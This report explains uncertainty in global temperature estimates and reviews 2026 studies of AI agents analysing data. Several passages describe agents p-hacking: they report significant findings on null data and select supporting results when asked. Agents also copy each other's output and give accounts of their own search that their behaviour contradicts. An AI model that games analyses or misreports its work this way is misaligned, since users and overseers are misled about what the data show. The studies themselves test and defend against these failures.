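In January 2026, WMO estimated that 2025 was 1.44 ± 0.13 °C warmer than the 1850–1900 average. The year was the third warmest in six of its eight datasets and the second warmest in the other two (DCENT and NASA's GISTEMP). In March, WMO changed the estimate to 1.43 ± 0.13 °C. According to Argus Media's *WMO says 2025 was 1.43°C above pre-industrial era* (2026), the later figure combines nine datasets, which may explain the change.

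Two of the individual datasets give these values, in °C above 1850–1900:

| Dataset | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HadCRUT5 | 1.46 | 1.53 | 1.41 ± 0.09 |
| Berkeley Earth | 1.47 | 1.52 | 1.44 ± 0.09 |

The HadCRUT5 values come from the dataset's producers. The 2025 value is in the Met Office's *2025 continues series of world's three warmest years*, and the 2023 and 2024 values are in the Climatic Research Unit's *Global Temperature 2024*. The three values average 1.47 °C, which matches the Met Office's published three-year average. Berkeley Earth's *Global Temperature Report for 2025* puts 2025 about 0.03 °C below 2023 and 0.08 °C below 2024, and the table's Berkeley Earth values for 2023 and 2024 are calculated from these differences.

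An assistant should take such values from the producers, because news articles can contain errors. In a January 2026 article, Hausfather gives 1.41 °C as the lowest of eight adjusted values for 2025, but the table above that sentence lists HadCRUT5 at 1.39 °C. Producers make mistakes too. The Climatic Research Unit's *Global Temperature 2025* gives 1.41 °C with a range of 1.32 to 1.49 °C, but a sentence further down the page puts 2025 "likely more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial". That was true of 2024, so it is probably left over from the previous year's report. An assistant that retrieved only that sentence would report a false result from an official source.

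None of these headline figures comes with a confidence level. The calculations below treat the margins as 95% margins, but an assistant should look up the level in the dataset's documentation.

### Why the baseline matters

A temperature "above 1850–1900" is the difference between two estimates, one for the year and one for the baseline, and both have errors. Osborn, in *HadCRUT5 Analysis global surface air temperature*, gives 2025 as 1.05 ± 0.04 °C above the 1961–1990 average. This margin is less than half as wide as the earlier one for the same dataset and year.

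In HadCRUT5, the world warmed by about 0.36 °C between the two baseline periods (1.41 − 1.05), and the uncertainty of that 0.36 °C accounts for the rest of the wider margin. Independent errors combine as squares, so it must contribute about 0.08 °C:

√(0.04² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.09

Nineteenth-century temperatures are uncertain because there were few observations and sailors measured the sea's temperature in buckets of water hauled on deck. Later readings came from ships' engine cooling intakes, and then from automated buoys. Each method gives slightly different readings, and the two main ocean datasets correct for this by different amounts. Berkeley Earth notes that research groups disagree about the total warming by more than 0.1 °C, which is often more than their own margins of error.

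Averaging more years doesn't remove an error in the baseline, because all the years share that baseline and the error shifts their average by the full amount. In *Global Temperature Record*, Osborn and Jones put the average for the ten years to 2025 at 0.92 ± 0.03 °C above 1961–1990 and 1.28 ± 0.10 °C above the late nineteenth century.

Most of WMO's margin also comes from the baseline. WMO adds 0.69 °C to each dataset's value relative to 1981–2010 to express it relative to 1850–1900. This offset has an uncertainty of 0.12 °C, and including the spread among the datasets raises the total only to 0.13 °C. If the total is the square root of the sum of the two squared uncertainties, the spread accounts for an uncertainty of about 0.05 °C.

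When someone compares two years, the baseline B drops out:

(T<sub>2025</sub> − B) − (T<sub>2023</sub> − B) = T<sub>2025</sub> − T<sub>2023</sub>

If the baseline B is 0.1 °C too low, both years look 0.1 °C too warm, and the difference between them stays the same. The planet's actual temperature is a more extreme case. WMO estimates it at 15.08 °C for 2025, with a margin of around 0.5 °C, but scientists can rank years that differ by only 0.05 °C.

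The baseline cancels only if both years come from the same dataset. Hausfather lists the 2025 values as each group reported them and after adjustment to a common baseline:

| Dataset | As reported (°C) | Common baseline (°C) | Rank of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GISTEMP (NASA) | 1.39 | 1.45 | 2 |
| DCENT | 1.53 | 1.44 | 2 |
| ERA5 (Copernicus) | 1.47 | 1.47 | 3 |
| JRA-3Q (Japan) | 1.46 | 1.46 | 3 |
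| Berkeley Earth | 1.44 | 1.44 | 3 |
| China-MST | 1.39 | 1.42 | 3 |
| NOAAGlobalTemp | 1.33 | 1.41 | 3 |
| HadCRUT5 | 1.41 | 1.39 | 3 |

The reported values for 2025 span 0.20 °C and the adjusted ones only 0.08 °C, so most of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in the nineteenth-century baseline. An assistant that compared 1.47 °C for 2025 in ERA5 with 1.46 °C for 2023 in HadCRUT5 would conclude that 2025 was warmer, although both datasets rank 2025 below 2023.

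### The chance that 2025 was warmer than 2023

The margin of a difference depends on the errors of both estimates and on how far those errors move together. If the standard errors are σ<sub>X</sub> and σ<sub>Y</sub> and the correlation between the errors is ρ, then

Var(X − Y) = σ<sub>X</sub>² + σ<sub>Y</sub>² − 2ρσ<sub>X</sub>σ<sub>Y</sub>

The square root of this variance is the standard error of the difference. A positive correlation makes it smaller, because errors that push both estimates the same way cancel.

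Berkeley Earth gives the uncertainty of a single recent year as approximately 0.03 °C. This must leave out the baseline, since the margin that includes it is 0.09 °C. The calculation then has four steps:

1. The difference is 2025 minus 2023, or −0.03 °C.
2. If 0.03 °C is a 95% margin, each year's standard error is 0.03 / 1.96 ≈ 0.015 °C.
3. If the remaining errors are uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference is 0.015 × √2 ≈ 0.022 °C.
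4. The difference is about 1.39 standard errors below zero. On a normal curve, 8% of the area lies beyond that point.

By this calculation, 2025 was 0.03 °C cooler than 2023, with a 95% margin of ±0.04 °C. There is about an 8% chance that 2025 was actually warmer. The same method gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that 2025 was warmer than 2024.

Reading the result as a probability requires the extra assumption that every size of difference was about equally plausible before anyone saw the data. The calculation also assumes that the errors follow a normal curve and that Berkeley Earth has estimated them correctly. The result changes if some of the other assumptions do:

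| Assumption | Chance that 2025 was warmer |
|---|---|
| As above | 8% |
| The errors of the two years have a correlation of 0.5 | 2.5% |
| The difference before rounding was 0.025 or 0.035 °C | 12% or 5% |
| The 0.03 °C is one standard error, not a 95% margin | 24% |

An assistant that used the published ±0.09 °C for each year and ignored the correlation would wrongly get 32%. Most of that margin comes from uncertainty in the shared baseline, so the errors of the two years have a correlation of about 0.89 (1 − 0.03²/0.09²). With this ρ, the formula gives 8% again.

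HadCRUT5 gives a similar answer. Its difference is −0.05 °C, and if the ±0.04 °C margin also applies to 2023, the chance is about 4%. Its users can avoid guessing the correlation, because the Met Office Hadley Centre's *HadCRUT.5.1.0.0 Data Download* provides the 200 alternative versions of the record as separate series. If `members` is a table with a row for each year and a column for each version, the calculation takes two lines:

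```
d = members.loc[2025] - members.loc[2023]
(d > 0).mean()
```

Subtracting one year's value from the other's within each version cancels any error the two years share. The resulting margin still needs to be widened somewhat, because the 200 versions leave out the uncertainty from areas without data. The files list that uncertainty separately.

None of these percentages accounts for the disagreement between datasets. In GISTEMP and DCENT, 2025 was the warmer year, so the same method would give a chance above 50%. The share of datasets that rank 2025 as warmer, two of eight or 25%, isn't a probability either, because the datasets aren't independent. Berkeley Earth and HadCRUT5 use the same ocean data, and NASA and NOAA also share theirs.

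### Trends and correlated observations

Correlation has the opposite effect on a trend or an average, where it makes the margin wider. A warm year often follows a warm year, so each new value adds less information than an independent one would. If r is the correlation between one year's departure from the trend line and the next year's, then n yearly values are worth roughly

n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

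independent values. With r = 0.6, 40 years are worth about 10. The standard error depends on the square root of that number, so it doubles.

Suppose an assistant fits a line to 40 years of river temperatures and finds warming of 0.15 °C per decade, with a standard error of 0.05 °C that assumes each year's deviation from the line is independent. It would report a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.25 °C per decade. If the deviations in consecutive years have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error should be 0.10 °C and the interval about −0.05 to 0.35 °C. The estimated trend is the same, but the interval now includes zero.

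The formula assumes that the correlation fades steadily from year to year, and r is hard to estimate from a short record. A rough correction is still much better than none, and standard regression functions don't make one unless the user asks. Switching to monthly data can make the problem worse. It increases the number of rows from 40 to 480, but neighbouring months are usually even more alike than neighbouring years, so the extra rows are much like the duplicated permits in the earlier example.

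### Relative and absolute changes

If a disease affects 2 in 10,000 people one year and 3 in 10,000 the next, an assistant can truthfully report "50% more cases". A rise from 20% of people to 30% is also a 50% increase. But the first rise adds one case per 10,000 people and the second adds 1,000, so a reader needs the rates for both years to judge how much the change matters.

The relative figure also doesn't show how much data it is based on. The increase is 50% whether the rates come from 10,000 people each year or a million. With 10,000 people, the rates are based on two cases and three, and the difference is 1 per 10,000 with a 95% margin of roughly ±4.4, so the underlying rate could easily have fallen. With a million people, the margin would be about ±0.44 per 10,000 and the rise would be clear.

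A percentage change in temperature above a baseline isn't meaningful, because it depends on the baseline chosen. In HadCRUT5, 2025 was 0.05 °C cooler than 2023, which is 3.4% less warming measured from 1850–1900 and 4.5% less measured from 1961–1990. An assistant should report the difference in degrees.

### How well models choose a test

A model that analyses data has to choose a method before it can report a margin. Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fisher-R1* with a benchmark of 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. Each task had a scientific question, a dataset and a description of the data. The model had to choose a statistical test, run it in R, and report a P value and whether the result was significant at the 5% level. The reference answers came from analyses in publications or teaching materials, which the researchers reran and experts checked.

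In one task, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had to determine whether the number of mutations in a tumour was related to the share of cancer cells in the sample. A few extreme values dominated the data. The model identified them but fitted a straight line anyway, and reported a highly significant relationship. A rank-based test, which gives extreme values less influence, found no significant relationship.

Miao and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. The looser score required only the right conclusion, and the stricter one also required a P value close to the reference. The tolerance was generous. For a reference value of 0.05, it stretched from about 0.014 to 0.14, as long as the conclusion matched. The table shows the average of three attempts, with the stricter score in brackets:

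| Model | Easier tasks (203) | Harder tasks (222) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93% (65%) | 58% (31%) |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87% (64%) | 66% (33%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 83% (46%) | 58% (27%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 79% (41%) | 52% (24%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71% (54%) | 47% (26%) |

The harder tasks needed more specialised methods or contained problems such as outliers. Since there are only two possible conclusions, GPT-5.4's 58% on these tasks isn't far above guessing. Nearly half of its correct conclusions came with a P value outside the tolerance. In some of these cases the model may have used a different but defensible test (discussed in the next section), but in others it was probably right by luck. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better.

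The researchers built Fisher-R1 by training Qwen2.5-Coder on example analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then rewarding it for P values close to the correct ones on simulated data. The training clearly helped, since the stricter score on the harder tasks rose from 24% to 33%. Fisher-R1 leads GPT-5.4 on that score by only 2.5 points, or five or six tasks, which is too small a difference to rank the two. By the stricter score, a smaller version of Fisher-R1 got 57% of tasks right when the data was clean but only 23% when the data was deliberately damaged, so noticing bad data remains a weakness.

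The benchmark doesn't score effect sizes or intervals, so a model could pass every task and still be unable to report how large an effect is. *StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) covers more of statistics, with 404 questions on 18 topics and 30 open-ended tasks adapted from modelling competitions. On the 404 questions, GPT-5.1 scored 68.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 66.3% and the best open model, Qwen2.5-72B, 60.6%. Only 11 questions were about confidence intervals, and GPT-5.1 got six of them right. The 95% interval for that score runs from about 28% to 79%, so the score is weak evidence of the model's ability.

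These scores probably understate how models do on ordinary questions, because when two open models both answered a question correctly, Zhu and colleagues usually rewrote it until at least one failed. Scores also depended heavily on the software around the model. On the 198 questions that required analysing a dataset, DeepSeek-V3 scored 54% in a basic setup and 85% in CrewAI, a framework for organising a model's work into steps. But software didn't explain all the errors. Zhu and colleagues examined 38 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong and Qwen2.5-72B got right, and found that 74% of the errors were statistical, such as choosing the wrong test or misreading a P value.

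On the open-ended tasks, the better of two systems built on DeepSeek-V3 averaged 62 out of 100. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, graded the reports partly on structure and originality, so this score is a weaker guide to whether the numbers in them were right.

### Effect sizes in a clinical dataset

Wu, Fu and colleagues checked effect sizes in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026). They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 data on 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, and compared its results with a published analysis. The 27 runs covered three kinds of request in three versions of the Claude app, with three attempts at each combination. In nine runs the model only proposed research questions. In the other 18 it analysed the data, following either its own plan or one from the researchers.

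One result was a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly an event happens in different groups. Here the event was reaching 70 letters on an eye chart. In the published analysis, the rate of reaching 70 letters was 43% higher for every five extra letters an eye could read at the start (hazard ratio 1.434).

| Hazard ratio reported by the model | Runs |
|---|---|
| Within 1% of 1.434 | 6 |
| 1.075, per letter instead of per five letters | 5 |
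| Between 1.22 and 1.33 | 5 |
| None usable | 2 |

The hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter is correct, because it compounds to about 1.44 over five letters. But eye doctors usually use the five-letter scale, and someone who compared 1.075 with the ratios in other studies would think that starting vision hardly mattered. A hazard ratio therefore needs to be reported with its unit.

The ratios between 1.22 and 1.33 were wrong. In most of the runs that produced them, the model had added the number of injections to the calculation, although the plan explicitly excluded it. The median times to each outcome were almost identical across all 17 completed runs, so agreement on a simple summary did not guarantee a correct effect size.

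Repeating an analysis didn't always reveal an error. In all six runs where the Chat and Code versions followed their own plans, the model left out the same 184 eyes because it used a strict inequality at a cut-off.

Wu and colleagues rated eight of the 17 written summaries as fully satisfactory, seven as having minor issues and two as seriously flawed. One of the flawed summaries claimed that a drug was superior on an outcome for which the published analysis had found no difference. In the other, a coding error had reversed the direction of an effect, and the model described the result as paradoxical but still reported it.

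The published analysis and the model's original runs both wrongly treated eyes as independent, although two eyes of the same patient tend to have similar outcomes. If every patient contributed two eyes and their outcomes had a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of a simple average should be about 26% larger than if the eyes were independent. The model also skipped standard checks of the method's assumptions. When the researchers later asked for these checks explicitly, it tested for overlapping variables in 17 of 18 runs. A builder can therefore get some of the missing checks by listing them in the instructions. The study covers one model and one dataset, so its error rates may not apply elsewhere.

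### Results just above and below 0.05

Even with a correct analysis, a model can misreport the result by classifying it as "significant" or "not significant". McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, described an imaginary trial in which 52% of patients recovered with drug A and 44% with drug B. They varied only the P value and asked whether a new patient would be more likely to recover with drug A.

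Changing the P value from 0.049 to 0.051 barely changes the evidence:

| P value | Difference in recovery (percentage points) | 95% interval | Chance that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.049 | 8 | 0.04 to 15.96 | 97.55% |
| 0.051 | 8 | −0.03 to 16.03 | 97.45% |

The last column is one minus half the P value, which holds if nothing was known about the drugs beforehand.

The researchers tested 12 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in August and September 2024, with 100 trials for each P value and wording, and later added OpenAI's o3 Mini. All five ChatGPT versions answered differently on the two sides of 0.05, and so did most of the others. GPT-4o described a P value of 0.049 as evidence of a difference in one trial and 0.051 as not enough evidence in another. It is defensible to answer "it cannot be determined" in both cases, since a single study doesn't settle the matter, but not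 to change the answer between 0.049 and 0.051.

Several models did better when asked which drug they would recommend. But some made mistakes when asked only to describe the data. In another imaginary study, one group of patients lived 8.2 months on average and the other 7.5. When the answer options weren't explicitly limited to the patients in the study, Claude 3 Sonnet chose "no different" in about half the trials.

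Adding a warning to the prompt didn't help. When McShane and colleagues included the American Statistical Association's principles on P values, one of which warns against basing conclusions only on a threshold, some models became more inconsistent. These models are all old now, so the results don't show how current ones behave. A builder can easily check a current assistant by giving it the same result with P values of 0.049 and 0.051 and comparing the answers.

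The P value for the temperature difference between 2023 and 2025 in Berkeley Earth's data is about 0.17. An assistant that relied on the significance threshold would report "no significant difference", and many readers would conclude that the two years were equally warm. But the same figures give a 92% chance that 2023 was warmer.

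## Testing how much the answer depends on analytic choices

The margins in the previous section cover the error within a single analysis, but not the effect of analytic choices, such as which records to exclude or which model to fit. Researchers have measured this effect by giving many teams the same data and the same question. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which 29 teams examined whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

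*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes two large projects. In one, 73 teams studied whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and they disagreed even about the direction of the effect. In the other, 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses on the same market data, and the spread between teams was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis. The finance project took 343 researchers a combined 27 years of work, so few people could repeat it. AI agents have greatly reduced the work this kind of study requires.

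### Giving many agents the same data

Bertran and colleagues replaced the human teams with coding agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs code until it finishes a task. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and an exact definition of the quantity to estimate, and made the other decisions itself. The three datasets were the red-card data, data from a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and data from American election surveys. A separate model read the full record of each run and rejected runs with invented results, the wrong quantity or other serious faults. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

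The runs that passed still produced different results. Using the election surveys, the agents tested whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely. The estimates ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as how many variables to control for and whether to pool the election years.

Gao and Xiao repeated the finance project with 150 Claude Code agents. Each agent had ten years of trades and price quotes for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index and estimated how six features of the market had changed per year. The table shows the range of the middle half of the estimates and the choice that explained the most variation between agents.

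| Feature | Median change per year | Range of the middle half (points) | Most important choice | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 5.8% | 10.7 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Quoted spread | −6.2% | 0.4 | Logarithm or plain value | 88% |
| Price impact | −10.3% | 10.3 | Type of measure | 62% |
| Volatility | 3.1% | 0.5 | Logarithm or plain value | 21% |
| Efficiency | −0.1% | 2.4 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
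| Realised spread | 4.8% | 5.3 | How to weight trades | 14% |

Dollar volume is the number of shares traded times their price, so it grows faster than share volume when prices rise. Among agents that used the same measure, the middle half of the estimates spanned at most 0.25 points. The agents had in effect answered two different questions precisely, and a data assistant should report both answers, as it would for any ambiguous question. For the last three features in the table, no single choice explained more than about a fifth of the variation, so the assistant can't resolve the disagreement by naming one choice.

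Gao and Xiao also tried to get the agents to agree. Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread almost unchanged. Showing every agent the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply, but largely because the agents imitated what they saw. In trial runs without isolated workspaces, agents had found and copied each other's output. Agreement among agents that have seen the same earlier answer is weak evidence that the answer is right.

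### Adding the spread to the margin

In the river example from the previous section, the water warmed by 0.15 °C per decade, with a standard error of 0.10 °C. Suppose that an assistant reruns the analysis with other defensible choices, such as a different start year or a different way of handling missing months, and that the resulting trends have a standard deviation of 0.12 °C per decade. If the two sources of error are independent, their squares add:

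√(0.10² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.156

The 95% interval then widens from about −0.05 to 0.35 °C per decade to about −0.16 to 0.46 °C.

More runs won't shrink the 0.12 because they all use the same river data, whereas each new reading of the lake added information. Dividing 0.12 by the square root of 150 runs would give 0.01, which measures only the uncertainty in the average of the assistant's runs.

The formula works best when there are many choices and each shifts the result a little. It would be misleading for trading volume, because the centre of the combined interval would fall between the dollar and share results, at a value that hardly any analysis supports.

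### Why repeated runs are not a random sample

The 0.12 is useful only if the reruns cover the range of defensible analyses, but an agent's reruns mostly show what its model tends to do. Suppose that one choice changes the trend by 0.3 °C per decade. However defensible that choice is, it contributes a standard deviation of 0.15 °C per decade if half the runs make it, 0.09 if one in ten does, and zero if none does.

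Gao and Xiao found that the two Claude models in their study, Opus and Sonnet, each favoured particular measures, so the total spread of results depended partly on the mix of 100 Sonnet and 50 Opus agents. Together, the agents also tried a narrower range of methods than the human teams had.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the immigration question to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each. Researchers can measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or by the number arriving. Claude Code's usual main analysis included both measures, which none of the 342 human analyses in the comparison did. Codex used the same basic type of regression in 95% of its runs. The agents' estimates were still broadly similar to the human ones, so unusual analytic choices don't necessarily lead to different results.

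An alternative to sampling is to list the choices first and run every combination. Gao and Xiao built a system for this and applied it to ten published studies:

1. One agent lists the choices that the study's analysts could have made.
2. A second agent rejects invalid options before anyone has seen an estimate.
3. A third agent runs all the remaining combinations.
4. A fourth agent reviews the code, and nobody reads the results until it passes.

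In one of the ten studies, 95% of the valid analyses had the same sign as the published result, but only 3% were also statistically significant. The 3% figure depends heavily on the second agent's decision to reject the original study's method of calculating standard errors. It also depends on which options the first agent listed, so it isn't the probability that the published claim is true. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) also notes that it is often unclear what to conclude from a large set of alternative analyses.

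### Sanity checks with shuffled data

Even a consistent answer may have little to do with the data. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, propose two checks for yes-or-no questions, both of which need many runs of the same agent:

1. The agent analyses the data and gives its answer as a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).
2. A program makes five versions of the task that should all have the same answer. It adds irrelevant columns, replaces the column names with generic ones, swaps the names around, or opens the question with a claim that the answer is yes or that it is no. The agent analyses each version 20 times, for a total of 100 scores.
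3. The program shuffles the values within each column independently. Every column keeps its average and spread, but the relationships between columns disappear. The agent repeats step 2 on the shuffled data for another 100 scores.
4. The "Yes" check tests whether the average score on the real data is reliably above 50. The program draws 100 of the real-data scores at random, with replacement, and averages them. It does this 10,000 times, and the answer passes if fewer than 5% of the averages are 50 or lower.
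5. The overlap check compares the scores on real and shuffled data.

If f<sub>real</sub> and f<sub>shuffled</sub> are smoothed curves of the two sets of scores, the overlap is

OVL = ∫ min(f<sub>real</sub>(x), f<sub>shuffled</sub>(x)) dx

It is 0 if the two sets have no scores in common and 1 if they are distributed identically. Rewolinski and colleagues require a value below 0.2. A simplified example with three bands of scores shows how it works:

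| Score | Real data | Shuffled data | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| 34–66 | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| 67–100 | 60% | 5% | 5% |

The last column adds up to 40%, so the overlap is 0.40. The agent usually answers yes on the real data, but its scores on meaningless data are too similar for the answer to pass.

Rewolinski and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, since superseded, on 11 datasets from published research:

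| Question | Average score, shuffled | Average score, real | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get higher ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than apes and baboons? | 27 | 94 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do dark-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23 | 64 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30 | 70 | 0.07 | Both |
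| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | "Yes" only |
| Do group size and location affect contests between monkey groups? | 25 | 30 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21 | 28 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page help people with dyslexia read faster? | 25 | 21 | 0.68 | Neither |
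| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30 | 21 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Do children copy others differently by age and culture? | 32 | 34 | 0.84 | Neither |

The agent leaned towards yes on the schools question, but its scores varied widely and weren't well separated from its scores on shuffled data. The question narrowly failed the test and would have passed with a threshold of 0.3. The mortgage question had a slightly lower average score but less overlap with the scores on shuffled data. For eight of the 11 datasets, five to ten runs were usually enough to reach the same classification as the full 100. For the schools question, even samples of nearly 50 runs matched the classification from the full 100 less than half the time.

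A user who ran the agent only once could have received a yes on any of the 11 questions. The agent occasionally gave a strong yes even on shuffled data, either because it misinterpreted statistical significance or because it tried several tests and relied on the one with the smallest P value.

Passing both checks shows that the agent is responding to a relationship in the data, but that relationship could still be too small to matter. When Rewolinski and colleagues replaced the shuffled data with data in which the variables explained 1% of the variation in the outcome, the red-card and mortgage questions no longer passed. The checks also can't establish a cause. If a hidden third factor links two columns, the link appears in the real data but not in the shuffled data, so a wrong causal claim would pass.

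One of the supposedly harmless changes may also not be harmless, because a column labelled "income" that contains ages might mislead a careful human. This probably didn't affect the results much, since the type of change explained less than 6% of the variation in scores on every dataset. Most of the variation came from running the same task again.

Having an agent estimate how stable an answer is would take less compute than rerunning the analysis many times. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second agent read each finished analysis and predict how many of 100 reruns would give a higher score. The rank correlation between these predictions and the share of actual runs that scored higher was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. The predictions also clustered between 30 and 70, whatever the analysis looked like. These predictions were a poor substitute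 for the reruns. The next section discusses better ways to score confidence.

### Comparing a result with its alternatives

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, propose a method for judging whether a reported result is typical of the analyses that someone could have run. An ordinary bootstrap keeps the analysis fixed and resamples the data. Their "Agentic Bootstrap" keeps the data fixed and samples different analyses:

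1. A language model writes descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs about the question, and of one with no stated belief.
2. Several agents take on each role. Each fits ten models in each of ten rounds, and a program logs all of them, including the ones the agent later drops.
3. Other agents review the logged analyses and remove those with major errors.
4. The remaining analyses form a distribution of possible results.

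The m-value measures how far out in this distribution a reported result t<sub>0</sub> lies:

m = 2 × min(share of results ≤ t<sub>0</sub>, share of results ≥ t<sub>0</sub>)

If 1.5% of the analyses give a result at least as negative as the reported one, the m-value is 0.03. The m-value describes how unusual a result is across analyses of the existing data, whereas a P value concerns new samples of data.

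For the immigration question, 4,392 analyses passed the review. The middle 95% of their estimates spanned 0.040, while the 95% interval of a single analysis was 0.014 wide on average. If the squares of the two widths add, the total width is about 0.042, so nearly all the uncertainty came from the choice of analysis, and an assistant that reported only a single analysis's interval would have left most of it out.

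Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for the analyses that human teams had reported. If these were typical of the distribution, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 17% for the agents. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of selective reporting, in which people tended to report their more striking results. It could also be that the agents overlooked some reasonable methods. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that no agent tried, and these analyses may look extreme only for that reason.

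Rebuilding the distribution with Codex gave the same classification for 93% of the human results. This suggests that the classification depends little on which agent is used, but it doesn't rule out gaps that both agents share. The m-value also depends on the roles given to the simulated researchers in the first step. If more of them were sceptics, a strong positive result would look more unusual.

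### Correcting a P value for the agent's search

An agent that chooses which of several results to report will find too many significant effects. Suppose that a minimum wage has no effect on employment, and that an agent tests teenagers and adults separately and reports the smaller P value. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%. With 20 groups, it is 64%. Researchers call this p-hacking when people do it deliberately, but the chance of a false positive is the same if the agent only meant to explore.

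Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't solve the problem, because they had also chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

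A human researcher can't forget the results and start again, but an agent can. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the P value:

1. The agent analyses the full data and reports an analysis with a P value, p.
2. A program draws many smaller samples from the data and runs the agent's finished code on each one. This is cheap, because it doesn't involve the agent.
3. The program sorts the samples into those where that code gives a P value of p or lower and those where it gives a higher one.
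4. The agent starts afresh on some samples from each group, and the program records how often it chooses the same analysis again.

Let a<sub>1</sub> be the share of reruns that choose the same analysis when its P value is p or lower, and a<sub>0</sub> the share when it is higher. Then

corrected P value = p × a<sub>1</sub> / (p × a<sub>1</sub> + (1 − p) × a<sub>0</sub>)

Suppose the reported P value is 0.03, and the agent chooses the same analysis in 60% of the favourable samples but only 20% of the others. The corrected P value is then 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.194), or about 0.085. If the agent chose the analysis equally often in both groups, the P value would remain 0.03.

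In simulations, the correction reduced the rate of false findings to nearly 5%. The agents differed widely on real data. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently used the same analysis. On the immigration data, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it was 2.4 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. Builders therefore can't rely on an agent's own account of how carefully it searched.

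The method requires data on independent units, such as people or households. Gunsilius and colleagues leave out time series and spatial data, in which neighbouring observations are related, so the method can't yet correct a trend in a temperature record. It also assumes that the user writes the prompt before seeing any results and doesn't ask follow-up questions, but people seldom use a data assistant this way. It corrects only for the search. If an agent always makes the same poor choice, the method makes no correction, because the choice doesn't depend on the result.

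For many questions, it is simpler to fix the analysis in advance. If the builder specifies the groups, the outcome and the statistical model before the assistant reads the data, there is no search across analyses to correct for. This makes the assistant less flexible, but routine questions rarely require it to devise a new analysis.

### When the user wants a particular answer

Selection is a greater danger when the user hopes for a certain result. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this with three prompts. One was neutral. Another told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The last told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted that hypothesis. The table shows how many of 20 runs ended by supporting the hypothesis:

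| Prompt | Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | Codex (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 3 |
| Stated belief | 5 | 4 |
| Instruction to select supporting results | 18 | 5 |

Claude Code's estimates changed much less than its verdicts. When it was instructed to select, the share of its estimates that were significant in the expected direction rose only from 19% to 26%, so checking only the estimates would have missed most of the instruction's effect.

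Alizadeh and colleagues then read the agents' plans and conclusions. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code often set a rule for its verdict, such as claiming support only if at least four of six estimates were negative and significant. Half of its neutral conclusions quoted such a rule, but only two of the 20 did after the instruction to select. In 12 of those 20 runs, the plan contained no rule for the verdict, and at least ten of the 12 ended in support. This suggests that a builder should have the program set the rule beforehand and apply it automatically. However, Codex almost never wrote down a rule under any prompt, and its verdicts hardly changed between prompts, so a missing rule can't be the whole explanation.

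Bertran and colleagues also found that encouraging agents to look for supporting results affected their conclusions more than telling them the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, which made only a modest difference. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking prompts, depending on the dataset. The auditing model rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement, compared with 23% of the neutral runs, so it screened out many of the bad analyses but left plenty of slanted ones. Rewolinski and colleagues cite an earlier study of Claude Code and Codex, by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), as further evidence that such systems need guardrails against p-hacking.

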